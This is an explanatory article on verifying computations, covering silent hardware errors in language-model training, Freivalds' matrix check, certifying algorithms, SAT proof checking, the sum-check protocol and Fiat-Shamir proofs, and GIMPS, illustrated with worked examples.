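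To remove them, the replay must start with the saved weights and the training program's other stored values, use the same data and random numbers, and perform its operations in the same order. Two healthy machines will then agree on every bit, and any mismatch indicates a fault. Ma and colleagues confirmed that 15 healthy machines agreed in this way before comparing any faulty ones. At ByteDance, making training deterministic changed the time per training step by no more than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

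A deterministic program can give different results each time it runs on a faulty chip, because the fault may depend on conditions nobody recorded, such as temperature. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run diverged. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that reproduced an error ranged from 100 per cent down to one in 100 million.

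This matters little to someone who only wants to check a result. If a fault rarely recurs, the second run will almost certainly be right, and the mismatch will reveal the error in the first. Finding the faulty chip is much harder, because a replay without errors doesn't prove that the chip is sound. As with tests on random inputs, a chip that errs in one replay out of 50 needs about 150 replays for a 95 per cent chance of showing an error. Zheng and colleagues estimated that if a fault appears once in 10,000 steps, finding the chip by conventional software replay takes about as much computing as training the whole model three times.

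### What faults do to a trained model

Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that a cloud platform had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both with the same data, so that any difference came from the hardware. The worst server got nearly 3 per cent of the values wrong in one part of the calculation, while several made no errors in the same test. Some wrong values were off by factors of more than 100. Yet the errors changed the gradient in any single step by at most 5.1 per cent of its size.

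When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the loss on the faulty servers stayed almost identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. On one server nothing differed until step 450, and then the weights diverged quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most servers, even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers inferred that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

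Training that takes a different path can still produce an equally good model. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than they would have if the training examples had been shuffled. But on one set of questions, where the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent, one faulty server's model scored zero because the loss had jumped near the end, too late for the training to recover. On other servers, similar jumps came earlier and did no lasting harm. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study of real faulty hardware, likewise reports that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

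Most of these runs failed to execute the stated program correctly, because they produced different weights from the ones it defines, but most still produced a useful model. A developer who watches only the loss may never learn that the hardware was faulty.

Researchers can study many more cases by simulating faults. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) derived error patterns from a circuit-level simulation of a GPU and injected them into 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and the number format, 57 to 76 per cent of runs ended within 1 per cent of the fault-free perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Faults in at most 1 per cent of training steps had no clear effect on perplexity. However, some models with near-normal perplexity scored lower than fault-free models on reading tests. That finding is less reassuring than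 Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning results, although it comes from much smaller models and simulated faults.

The number format affected how visible the damage was. With 8-bit numbers, 41.9 per cent of the smaller model's runs crashed, but only 0.5 per cent finished with noticeably different perplexity. With one common 16-bit format, 16.7 per cent crashed and 11.0 per cent finished with noticeably different perplexity. A crash wastes time, but it alerts the developer. Many training programs also check for "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero, and skip a step when it appears. This check saved many runs in the experiment, but it can't catch an error that leaves an ordinary-looking number.

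### Detecting and repeating a bad step

Repeating every training step would double the computation. A short proof can in principle replace the second run, but producing one usually takes far more work than the original run. Several groups have therefore built lightweight checks that flag which steps to repeat.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Their alarm tracks how much the weights change at each step. If that amount jumps far more than it did early in training, the program repeats the step. Lower loss is better in these results, which they measured after 10,000 steps:

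| Model size (weights) | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspect steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set the unprotected models back about 30 to 40 steps, and the alarm slowed training by about 1 per cent. The researchers switched off the injected faults during the repeated steps, so the second run was always right and the recovery looks complete. A real faulty chip might err again. They also injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so that the effects would appear in a practical amount of time.

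An alarm triggered by a large jump can miss errors that do their damage slowly. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found such errors in the part of a language model that calculates how strongly each word should draw on the others. Faults there barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest lasting deviation of any the team injected into the model's forward calculation. When the team tried an alarm like Altenbernd and colleagues' against small faults in a model with a billion weights, it reduced the excess loss only from 0.017 to 0.011 and slowed training by 12 per cent. Their own method runs the vulnerable calculation twice at every step and compares short fingerprints of the two results, alongside other protections. It brought the excess close to zero and slowed training by 1.65 per cent on that model and 6.76 per cent on another. However, the team was comparing its own method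 with a rival and chose the faults itself. Like Altenbernd and colleagues, it also switched the faults off for the repeated steps.

Running a calculation twice on one chip and comparing the results catches an error unless a fault corrupts both runs in the same way. Xia and colleagues assume it won't, because they model faults as momentary. But every fault that Lei and colleagues detected in production came from a permanently defective GPU and could recur on it. In 920,000 replays of one matrix multiplication, a faulty GPU gave only three distinct wrong answers, so two bad runs on it could easily match. Where the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the wrong answers were a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

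Lei and colleagues' system for ByteDance uses quick consistency checks to flag suspicious calculations, then confirms them when a GPU would otherwise be idle, often by replaying them. It slowed jobs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 per cent. After the company deployed it, other methods found only one further incident. This is stronger evidence than an injection experiment because the faults were real, but the count excludes any errors that no method detected.

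Doing the second run on a different device is safer. When Zheng and colleagues suspect a fault, they split the cluster in half, give both halves the same data, and compare fingerprints of the results at several points in the model. This slows training by 3 per cent during the check and locates the faulty group of machines within hours. ByteDance has used the method to resolve 40 incidents. Meta describes a way to look for faults before anyone suspects them. Spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps from the same checkpoint, and training stops on any machine whose result differs. If the spare machines repeat one step in 100, they will miss an isolated error 99 times out of 100. A chip that errs at every step has a 95 per cent chance of being caught within about 300 steps.

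## Checking the answer instead of the program

Someone with a flawed Pentium could have caught its best-known error with one multiplication. The chip gave 1.33373907 for 4195835/3145727. Multiplying that quotient by 3145727 gives about 4195579, which is 256 too small. This check needs no second processor and no published answer. Many other problems have answers that are easier to check than to find.

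Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this observation into a general method: check each output as it arrives, whatever program or machine produced it. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition of a program checker. The checker receives a program, one input and a number k that sets the level of confidence. It may run the program on other inputs too. It then reports "correct" or "buggy", and it must meet two conditions:

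- If the program is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, either report is acceptable.

A checker could meet both conditions by solving the problem with a correct program and comparing the results, so Kompella and Adleman look for fast checkers. Excluding calls to the program being checked, a fast checker's running time must grow more slowly with input size than that of any program that solves the problem. The checker must therefore also use a different method, which makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

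Their own checker tests programs that raise a number to a power and keep the remainder after a division, an operation that much encryption depends on. For example, 3⁵ is 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. To test that answer, the checker can use the fact that 3⁵ × 3² = 3⁷. It runs the program on 3² and 3⁷, gets the remainders 2 and 3, and confirms that 5 × 2 = 10 also leaves 3. If the program had returned 4 for 3⁵, the checker would report a bug, because 4 × 2 = 8 leaves 1 instead of 3.

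A program that always returns 1 would pass this check, since 1 × 1 = 1. Metamorphic tests have the same weakness. Kompella and Adleman avoid this weakness by first testing that the program is right for most exponents, starting with small ones for which the checker can calculate the power directly. The checker then picks the second exponent at random, so if the answer on the given input is wrong, the other answers it is checked against will probably be right and the rule will fail. The usual method of calculating a power takes a number of multiplications proportional to the number of binary digits in the exponent, while the checker's own work grows only with the logarithm of that number. For an exponent with 2,048 binary digits, the logarithm is 11. But the checker also has to run the program many times.

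### A random test for matrix products

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check for matrix products that doesn't call the program again at all. Suppose a program returns 51 instead of 50 as the last entry for the shopping matrices:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

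The checker sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. It multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times r. If C is the product AB, then A(Br) and Cr are always equal.

For the household, r selects which shops' prices to add. With r = (1,1), a loaf from each shop costs 5 + 6 = 11 and a bottle from each costs 7 + 8 = 15. The two orders then cost 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. C gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 51 = 94, so C is wrong. With r = (1,0), the test uses only shop X's prices and misses the error, which is in shop Y's column.

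| r | Shops included | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1,0) | X | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0,1) | Y | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1,1) | X and Y | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Two of the four vectors expose this error, and for any wrong product at least half of them do. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. Multiplying this row by r gives

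$$s + d\,r_j$$

where s is the contribution of the row's other entries. Fix all the coin tosses except the one for $r_j$. The result is s if $r_j$ = 0 and s + d if $r_j$ = 1. These two numbers differ by d, so they can't both be zero, and at least one value of $r_j$ exposes the error. One round therefore detects a wrong product with probability at least one half. If the checker repeats the test with k independent vectors, a wrong product passes every round with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds, this is less than one in a million.

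The vector (1,1) caught the error above, but no single vector catches every error. If C had 20 and 21 in its first row instead of 19 and 22, with the other entries correct, the two errors would cancel in the sum and (1,1) would miss them. Because the checker chooses r at random, the bound holds for every wrong product, however the error arose. It is much stronger than the bound from testing a program on random inputs, from which we can infer little about inputs of another kind. But whoever supplies C must not know r in advance. If they knew it would be (1,0), they could put any numbers in shop Y's column without being caught.

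Choosing the entries of $r$ from a larger range makes each round more reliable. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to language model outputs, uses a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which every nonzero element has a reciprocal. At most one value of $r_j$ can let an error go undetected, so in a field with a billion elements a single round fails to detect an error with probability at most one in a billion.

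Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while each round of Freivalds' test takes on the order of n² operations. For n = 1,000, the full product takes about two billion additions and multiplications, and 20 rounds take about 80 million. The shopping matrices are too small to benefit, since one round takes 10 operations and multiplying again takes only 12.

*Maverick* points out that the test doesn't save work on a single product of a matrix and a vector, because calculating rᵀA takes about as much work as the product. (The T means that r is written as a row.) But a neural network multiplies the same weights by many different vectors, so a checker can calculate rᵀA once and store it. After that, each check takes about 2n multiplications for a matrix with n rows and columns. If n is 4,096, that is 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the product.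 Wasserman and Blum propose letting checkers prepare and store random numbers in this way in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*. The drawback is that an error that passes once will pass every time it recurs, until the checker changes r.

Researchers have long looked for a test of order n² that works without random numbers. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that refinements had cut the number of random bits from n to about log n, but not to zero. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, claims that in exact arithmetic on real numbers, any non-random check that is right on every input takes essentially as much work as multiplying the matrices. This would rule out a test of order n² only if multiplication needs more work than that, which was an open question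 in 2018. To show that it does, Chen relies on an OpenAI preprint that puts the work at about $n^{9/4}$. Generative AI developed the core of Chen's own proof, and Chen invites others to verify it, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

Non-random checks can be fast if the user knows that there are few errors. Suppose the household knows that at most one entry of C is wrong. Adding the two shops together showed that the second order's total is 1 too high. Adding the two orders together gives 4 loaves and 6 bottles, which cost 62 at X and 72 at Y, but the columns of C add up to 62 and 73. So the error must be in the second order at shop Y, where the right entry is 51 − 1 = 50. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) shows that correcting one wrong entry takes on the order of n² operations, and extends the approach to several errors.

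Similar sums can catch errors caused by faulty hardware with much less computation than a second run. Turmon, Granat and colleagues use them to check matrix calculations in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*. The checker has to allow for rounding, so it can miss very small errors.

### Answers that come with certificates

Freivalds' test needs only the input and the output. For many other problems, checking is easy only if the program also supplies a certificate, extra data that a checker uses to confirm the answer. An algorithm that supplies a certificate with every answer is called a certifying algorithm.

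*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) traces the modern use of the idea to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. In 1991 the library gained a program that decides whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, can be drawn without edges crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug. The program already produced a drawing whenever its answer was yes, and they decided that it should also justify a no. By 2011, Alkassar and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer had published a survey of them.

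One example is colouring a graph's points with two colours. Suppose a teacher wants to put pupils in two rooms so that no two who quarrel share a room. The pupils are the points of the graph, the quarrels are its edges, and the rooms are the colours. If such a division exists, the program returns it as the certificate, and the checker confirms that every quarrel is between pupils in different rooms.

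If no division exists, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of quarrels. Say Ann quarrels with Ben, Ben with Cara, Cara with Dan, Dan with Eve, and Eve with Ann. If Ann is in room 1, Ben must be in room 2, Cara in room 1, Dan in room 2 and Eve in room 1. But Eve quarrels with Ann, who is also in room 1. The checker only has to confirm that these five quarrels are on the teacher's list and form a ring. The programmer needs the harder fact that an odd ring exists whenever no division does, because it guarantees that the program can always find a certificate, but the teacher can check the certificate without knowing this.

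Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. In linear programming, the task is to make a quantity as large or as small as possible within limits, where the quantity and the limits are all weighted sums. Suppose a baker earns 3 per loaf and 5 per cake. With x loaves and y cakes, the oven allows x + y ≤ 4 and the flour allows x + 3y ≤ 6. A program recommends 3 loaves and 1 cake, which earn 14. It is easy to confirm that this plan stays within the limits, but a better one might exist. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2 for the oven and 1 for the flour. Multiplying each limit by its number and adding the results gives

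$$2(x+y)+1(x+3y)=3x+5y\le 2\cdot4+1\cdot6=14$$

The middle expression is exactly the baker's earnings, so no plan can earn more than 14. In general, suppose the task is to maximise c·x for quantities x ≥ 0 that satisfy Ax ≤ b. The certificate is a solution u ≥ 0 of the dual problem, which requires Aᵀu ≥ c. Then

$$c\cdot x\le (A^{T}u)\cdot x=u\cdot(Ax)\le u\cdot b$$

for every permitted x. If the program's x and u make the two ends equal, x is optimal. Whenever an optimum exists, there is also a u that proves it.

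*Certifying Algorithms* (Mehlhorn, 2014) describes an error in version 4.2 of the mathematics software Mathematica. The program returned 2 as the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, and infinity as the largest. Subtracting x = 1 from x = 2 gives 0 = 1, which proves that no such x exists.

### Proofs from logic solvers

Certificates are particularly useful when a program searches a huge number of possibilities and reports that none of them works. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If it finds them, anyone can put them into the formula and check. If it reports that none exist, the user has nothing to check unless the solver also supplies a proof. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that in security work, a report that no solution exists can mean that no attack exists, so a wrong report gives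 false assurance.

Solvers usually take formulas as lists of clauses, all of which must be true. Philipp's example has four:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The solver's proof has two steps. Step 5 adds clause 5, "x", citing clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, which would make clause 2 false, so x must be true. Step 6 derives a contradiction from clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then makes y true, which makes clause 4 false, so no setting of x and y satisfies clauses 1 to 4.

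In the common proof format DRAT, the solver lists the new clauses without saying which earlier ones they depend on, so the checker has to search for them. The newer LRAT format identifies those earlier clauses, as in the example. Both formats also allow a step that doesn't follow logically from the earlier clauses, as long as it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that with the solver CaDiCaL, checking an LRAT proof has become faster than solving the formula.

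Proofs of this kind can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that however the positive whole numbers are coloured red and blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They used one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives the clauses "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅", which together prevent all three numbers from having the same colour. A colouring that avoids single-coloured triples exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and fits in 978 bytes at one bit per number, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. The proof was too long for a person to read, but a checking program confirmed it.

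The proof was about a formula, so it establishes the mathematical result only if the formula represents the colouring problem correctly. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp proved that it does, using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

For some kinds of solver, proofs still take a lot of computing time to produce and check. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added proof logging to a solver that looks for the best assignment by some measure, not just any that works. With logging, the solver failed on six of the 701 problems it could handle without it. The median slowdown was 19 per cent, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs took so much longer than solving the problems that the researchers didn't consider it practical yet.

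A proof can also contain steps that the checker accepts without verifying. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) searches for every solution to a problem by adding a clause to rule out each solution after the solver finds it. These clauses don't follow from the original formula, and the proof marks them as trusted. The final result that no solutions remain is therefore correct only if the program that added the clauses ruled out nothing but the solutions already found.

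### Verifying the checker

A wrong checker can accept wrong answers, and even short checkers contain mistakes. Alkassar and colleagues describe a mistake in a published LEDA checker for a matching problem, in which a dating service wants to arrange as many pairs as possible without putting anyone in two pairs. In the simplest case, the certificate marks some clients so that every possible pair includes a marked one. Since nobody can be in two pairs, a plan can't have more pairs than there are marked clients. A plan with as many pairs as marked clients is therefore the largest possible.

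The published checker omitted the test that nobody appears in more than one pair. Suppose the only possible pairs are Ann with Ben and Ben with Cara. A faulty program proposes both pairs and marks Ann and Ben. The checker accepts this plan, even though it gives Ben two dates, because every possible pair includes a marked client and the number of proposed pairs equals the number of marked clients.

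Alkassar and colleagues removed this kind of risk by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. They proved that the checker's code accepts exactly the right certificates, that a valid certificate implies a largest matching, and that the lists in the computer's memory correspond to the graphs in the theorem. Such proofs are much more practical for a short checker than for the program that finds the matching. That program can still produce a wrong matching, but the proofs guarantee that the checker will reject it, as long as the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything this guarantee depends on, such as the verification tools, the compiler and the hardware that runs the checker.

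SAT researchers have also verified proof checkers, including one for LRAT. This matters because checkers can have errors too. Philipp reports errors in three checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, that could let false claims through. He also reports wrong "no solution" answers from five solvers. In his own system, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. Most of the system's certificate formats have two separately written, verified checkers. His LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on one processor thread and faster on eight.

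One of Philipp's tests found a gap between the proof and what the user saw. Swapping the commands that end the program made it print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, but the altered program still passed formal verification. The original proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of message, although the few lines that print it remain in the trusted base. The human review also remains there, because the tools can't check whether a specification expresses what its authors meant.

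### Where certificates fall short

For some yes-or-no problems, nobody knows a short certificate for one of the answers. A Hamiltonian path is a route along the edges of a graph that visits every point exactly once. If a graph has one, the path is the certificate. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, consider how a program could prove that a graph has none. The program could list every route and show that each one fails, but 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. It could also translate the question into a logical formula and supply a solver's proof that the formula can't be satisfied, but nobody can guarantee a short proof. If every unsatisfiable formula had a proof of reasonable length, NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most researchers believe are different, would be the same.

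Mehlhorn proved that every deterministic program can be made certifying without becoming much slower. But a program that searches for years may need a certificate that takes years to check. Alkassar and colleagues also call the construction artificial, because it requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which most users of certificates want to avoid.

A checker must also test the whole specification. Suppose a program sorts the prices 8, 5, 7, 6 and returns 5, 5, 7, 8. A checker that tests only the order will accept this list, even though the 6 is missing and there is an extra 5. In Namjoshi and Zuck's solution, the program also reports where each item came from. For the correct result 5, 6, 7, 8, the certificate is 2, 4, 3, 1, the items' positions in the original list. The checker confirms that each item matches the one at its reported position and that every position appears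 exactly once. The faulty result would fail this check because both 5s would have to come from position 2.

Without this certificate, a checker can compare a summary of each list that doesn't depend on the order of the items. A sum is too weak, since 5, 6, 7, 8 and 6, 6, 6, 8 both add up to 26. A checker by Deavours uses hash functions instead and has a small probability of error.

Even a perfect checker with a complete specification covers only the answers it has checked. Certificates therefore take much less work than a proof about every input. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two compiler steps of the same kind, each about 1,000 lines of code. Proving one correct for all programs took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of expert work, while adding certificates to the other took 200 lines of code and three weeks.

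A user who checks each answer instead of the program still doesn't know whether the next run will succeed. If the checker rejects an answer, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and only its certificate wrong. Either way, the user has no answer to rely on until someone fixes the program or finds another one. That may be acceptable for a compiler, which a programmer can run again with different settings, but not for a program that steers an aircraft.

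## Proofs that a stated program was run

Many programs produce answers that are hard to check. When a language model replies to a prompt, no certificate can confirm the reply, and often nobody has specified what a correct one would be. The user may still want to know whether the company ran the model it advertises. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a user who receives only text can't tell which model wrote it, whether the company stored the model's weights at lower precision than it claimed, or whether it cut the answer short.

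Cryptographers have developed a way for a company to prove that a stated program, given a stated input, returned a stated output. The company attaches the proof to the output, and the user can check it with far less computing than running the model again would take. Rerunning the model also requires the weights and the hardware, and rounding can make even runs of the same program differ.

### Interactive proofs

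In an interactive proof, a prover claims a result and a verifier, usually with much less computing power, tests the claim by asking random questions. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, but it may also accept a false claim if a dishonest prover is lucky. The soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim.

According to the lecture notes *Lecture 20*, proofs since Euclid had been lists of formulas that follow from axioms by fixed rules, until Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. Researchers have since adapted these to quantum devices and to debates between AI systems.

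Freivalds' test works in much the same way, with the random vector as the verifier's only question. Longer computations need several questions, and each answer limits what the prover can say next.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, tests a claim that a large number of terms add up to a given total. Take the polynomial

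$$g(x,y)=2x+xy+3y$$

and let x and y each be 0 or 1. The four values of g are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so their sum is 11. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that prover and verifier keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover claims that the sum is 11, and the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as a variable. This gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 3, which it sends to the verifier.
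2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4. Since 5×4 + 3 = 23, the prover must now show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 23.
4. The prover sends g(4,Y) = 7Y + 8. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 10. The prover's expression gives 7×10 + 8 = 78. The verifier calculates g(4,10) = 8 + 40 + 30 = 78 itself and accepts.

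This saves the verifier no work when the sum has only four terms. With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and, as *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) emphasises, a single evaluation of g. The prover still has to go through all the terms.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. It needs a linear expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it can't send 5X + 3. Say it sends 6X + 3 instead. Because 101 is prime, two different linear expressions modulo 101 agree for at most one value of X, and these two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover is left with a true claim and can answer honestly from then on.

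With any other challenge, the claim remains false. If the verifier picks 4, the prover has to defend 6×4 + 3 = 27, although the true value is 23. The prover might send 11Y + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27. This agrees with the true expression, 7Y + 8, only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 10, the prover's expression gives 118, or 17 modulo 101. The verifier calculates the true value, 78, and rejects the claim.

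The prover therefore escapes with probability at most 1/101 in each of the two rounds, and a false sum passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. In general, for n variables that each appear to at most the power d, and a field (a number system of the kind *Maverick* uses) with q elements, the bound is

$$\frac{nd}{q}$$

Practical systems use a very large q. Solberg's prover, Sable, draws these challenges from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so with 30 variables and d = 2, the bound would be below one in 10³⁵.

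### From a program to a sum

An entry of a matrix product is already a sum. The second shopping order costs 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 at shop X. If K = 0 stands for loaves and K = 1 for bottles, 3 + K gives the two quantities and 5 + 2K gives the two prices. The claim is then that (3 + K)(5 + 2K), summed over K = 0 and K = 1, equals 43.

The prover sends 2K² + 11K + 15. Its values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 28, which add up to 43. The verifier picks K = 10, where the expression equals 325, or 22 modulo 101. It then calculates 13 × 25 from the quantities and prices and also gets 325. If the machine had returned 59, the prover would have needed a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of K, so the error would pass with probability at most 2/101.

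Most programs do more than multiply matrices. Designers turn them into sums in several steps.

1. They write the program as equations in a finite field, one for each elementary operation. For the entry above, u = 3×5, v = 4×7 and w = u + v. In other words, u − 15, v − 28 and w − u − v must all be zero.
2. The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value. It then sends a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes these values. It can't change them afterwards, but it can reveal chosen ones and prove that they match the fingerprint.
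3. The verifier picks a random weight for each equation. The claim is now that the weighted sum of all the expressions is zero.
4. The two run the sum-check protocol on this sum. For the last step, the verifier needs the recorded values combined at one random point. The prover supplies the result, with a proof that it matches the commitment.

The random weights make it unlikely that errors cancel. If the prover records u = 16, v = 28 and w = 43, the three expressions are 1, 0 and −1, which without weights add up to zero although two of the equations are false. With random weights modulo 101, the errors cancel only if the first and third weights are equal, which has probability 1/101.

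Neural networks also use functions that are awkward to build from addition and multiplication. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the designers list all valid input-output pairs for these functions in a table, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Comparing only remainders can let a wrong answer pass. Modulo 101, 43 and 144 are equal, so a prover could claim a price of 144 when the correct price is 43. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg had to prove that neither side of any equation can reach it. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of that prime.

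The sum-check protocol alone can't make a proof much shorter than the data the prover relies on (ZKProof, 2020). Adding a commitment keeps the proof short, but the guarantee then covers only provers who can't break the cryptography behind the commitment. Cryptographers therefore call the result an argument, though most people still say "proof". *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) argues that the fastest systems of this kind are the ones that use sum-check cleverly.

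### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part. A transcript doesn't convince anyone else, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the "random" questions in advance. A company with millions of users also can't run a separate interactive proof for every reply.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting the prover generate the challenges with a hash function. In the small example, the prover would hash the polynomial g, the claimed sum 11 and its message 5X + 3, and use the remainder modulo 101 as the first challenge. It would then hash everything so far, including 7Y + 8, to get the next challenge. If the prover alters a message, the challenge changes unpredictably. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check by recalculating the hashes.

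The prover can now also test false proofs in private as often as it likes. With a soundness error of 2/101, it would need only about 50 attempts to find one that passes. Real systems therefore need a much smaller error. Solberg puts Sable's at 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹, partly because the prover must also solve a puzzle designed to take a lot of computation.

Such figures assume that the hash function behaves like a random one. But a real hash function is a fixed program, and *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this difference can matter. It studied a widely used type of proof based on the GKR protocol, which uses sum-check to turn a claim about one layer of a program into a claim about the layer before it. Researchers already knew of protocols that become unsafe with any real hash function, but those had all been designed to fail.

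For any hash function, Khovratovich and colleagues could construct a program and an accepted proof of a false statement about that program. Given any program and any desired output, they could also rewrite the program so that it computed the same function but had an accepted proof of that output. A security guarantee for these proofs would therefore have to depend on the program's code as well as the function it computes.

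In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. The attack requires a specially built program, so the danger is greatest for a verifier who lets the prover supply the program. The result gives little reason to doubt a proof about an ordinary program that the verifier chose, but it removes the general assurance that many designers had relied on.

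### How GIMPS stopped running every test twice

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is a volunteer project that looks for primes of the form 2ᴾ − 1. One way to test such a number is to start with 3 and square it P times, keeping only the remainder after division by 2ᴾ − 1. If the number is prime, the final remainder is 9. For P = 7, the number is 127 and the remainders are

3 → 9 → 81 → 84 → 71 → 88 → 124 → 9

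The largest known prime, which GIMPS found in October 2024, has P = 136,279,841 and more than 41 million digits, so this test takes about 136 million squarings of enormous numbers. If the number isn't prime, the test gives a final remainder other than 9 but doesn't find a divisor, so the volunteer has no simple certificate to offer. An undetected error could make the project miss a prime.

For almost 25 years, GIMPS dealt with this by running each test again on another computer, usually about eight years later. The second run took as long as the first. The software also shifted the binary digits of the starting value by a random amount, so that a programming error would be unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the historical error rate at about 1.5 per cent for tests in which the software reported no serious error, and about 50 per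 cent for those in which it did. These figures are for the Lucas–Lehmer test, another long series of squarings and the only primality test the project used before 2018.

In 2018 GIMPS adopted a new test with an error check by Robert Gerbicz that catches almost all hardware errors during the run. The project still needed second runs to guard against faulty software and forged results. Then Mihai Preda, who had written software for the search, came across cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak's method for proving the result of repeated squaring.

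Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x repeatedly, T times in all, gives y:

$$x^{2^T}=y$$

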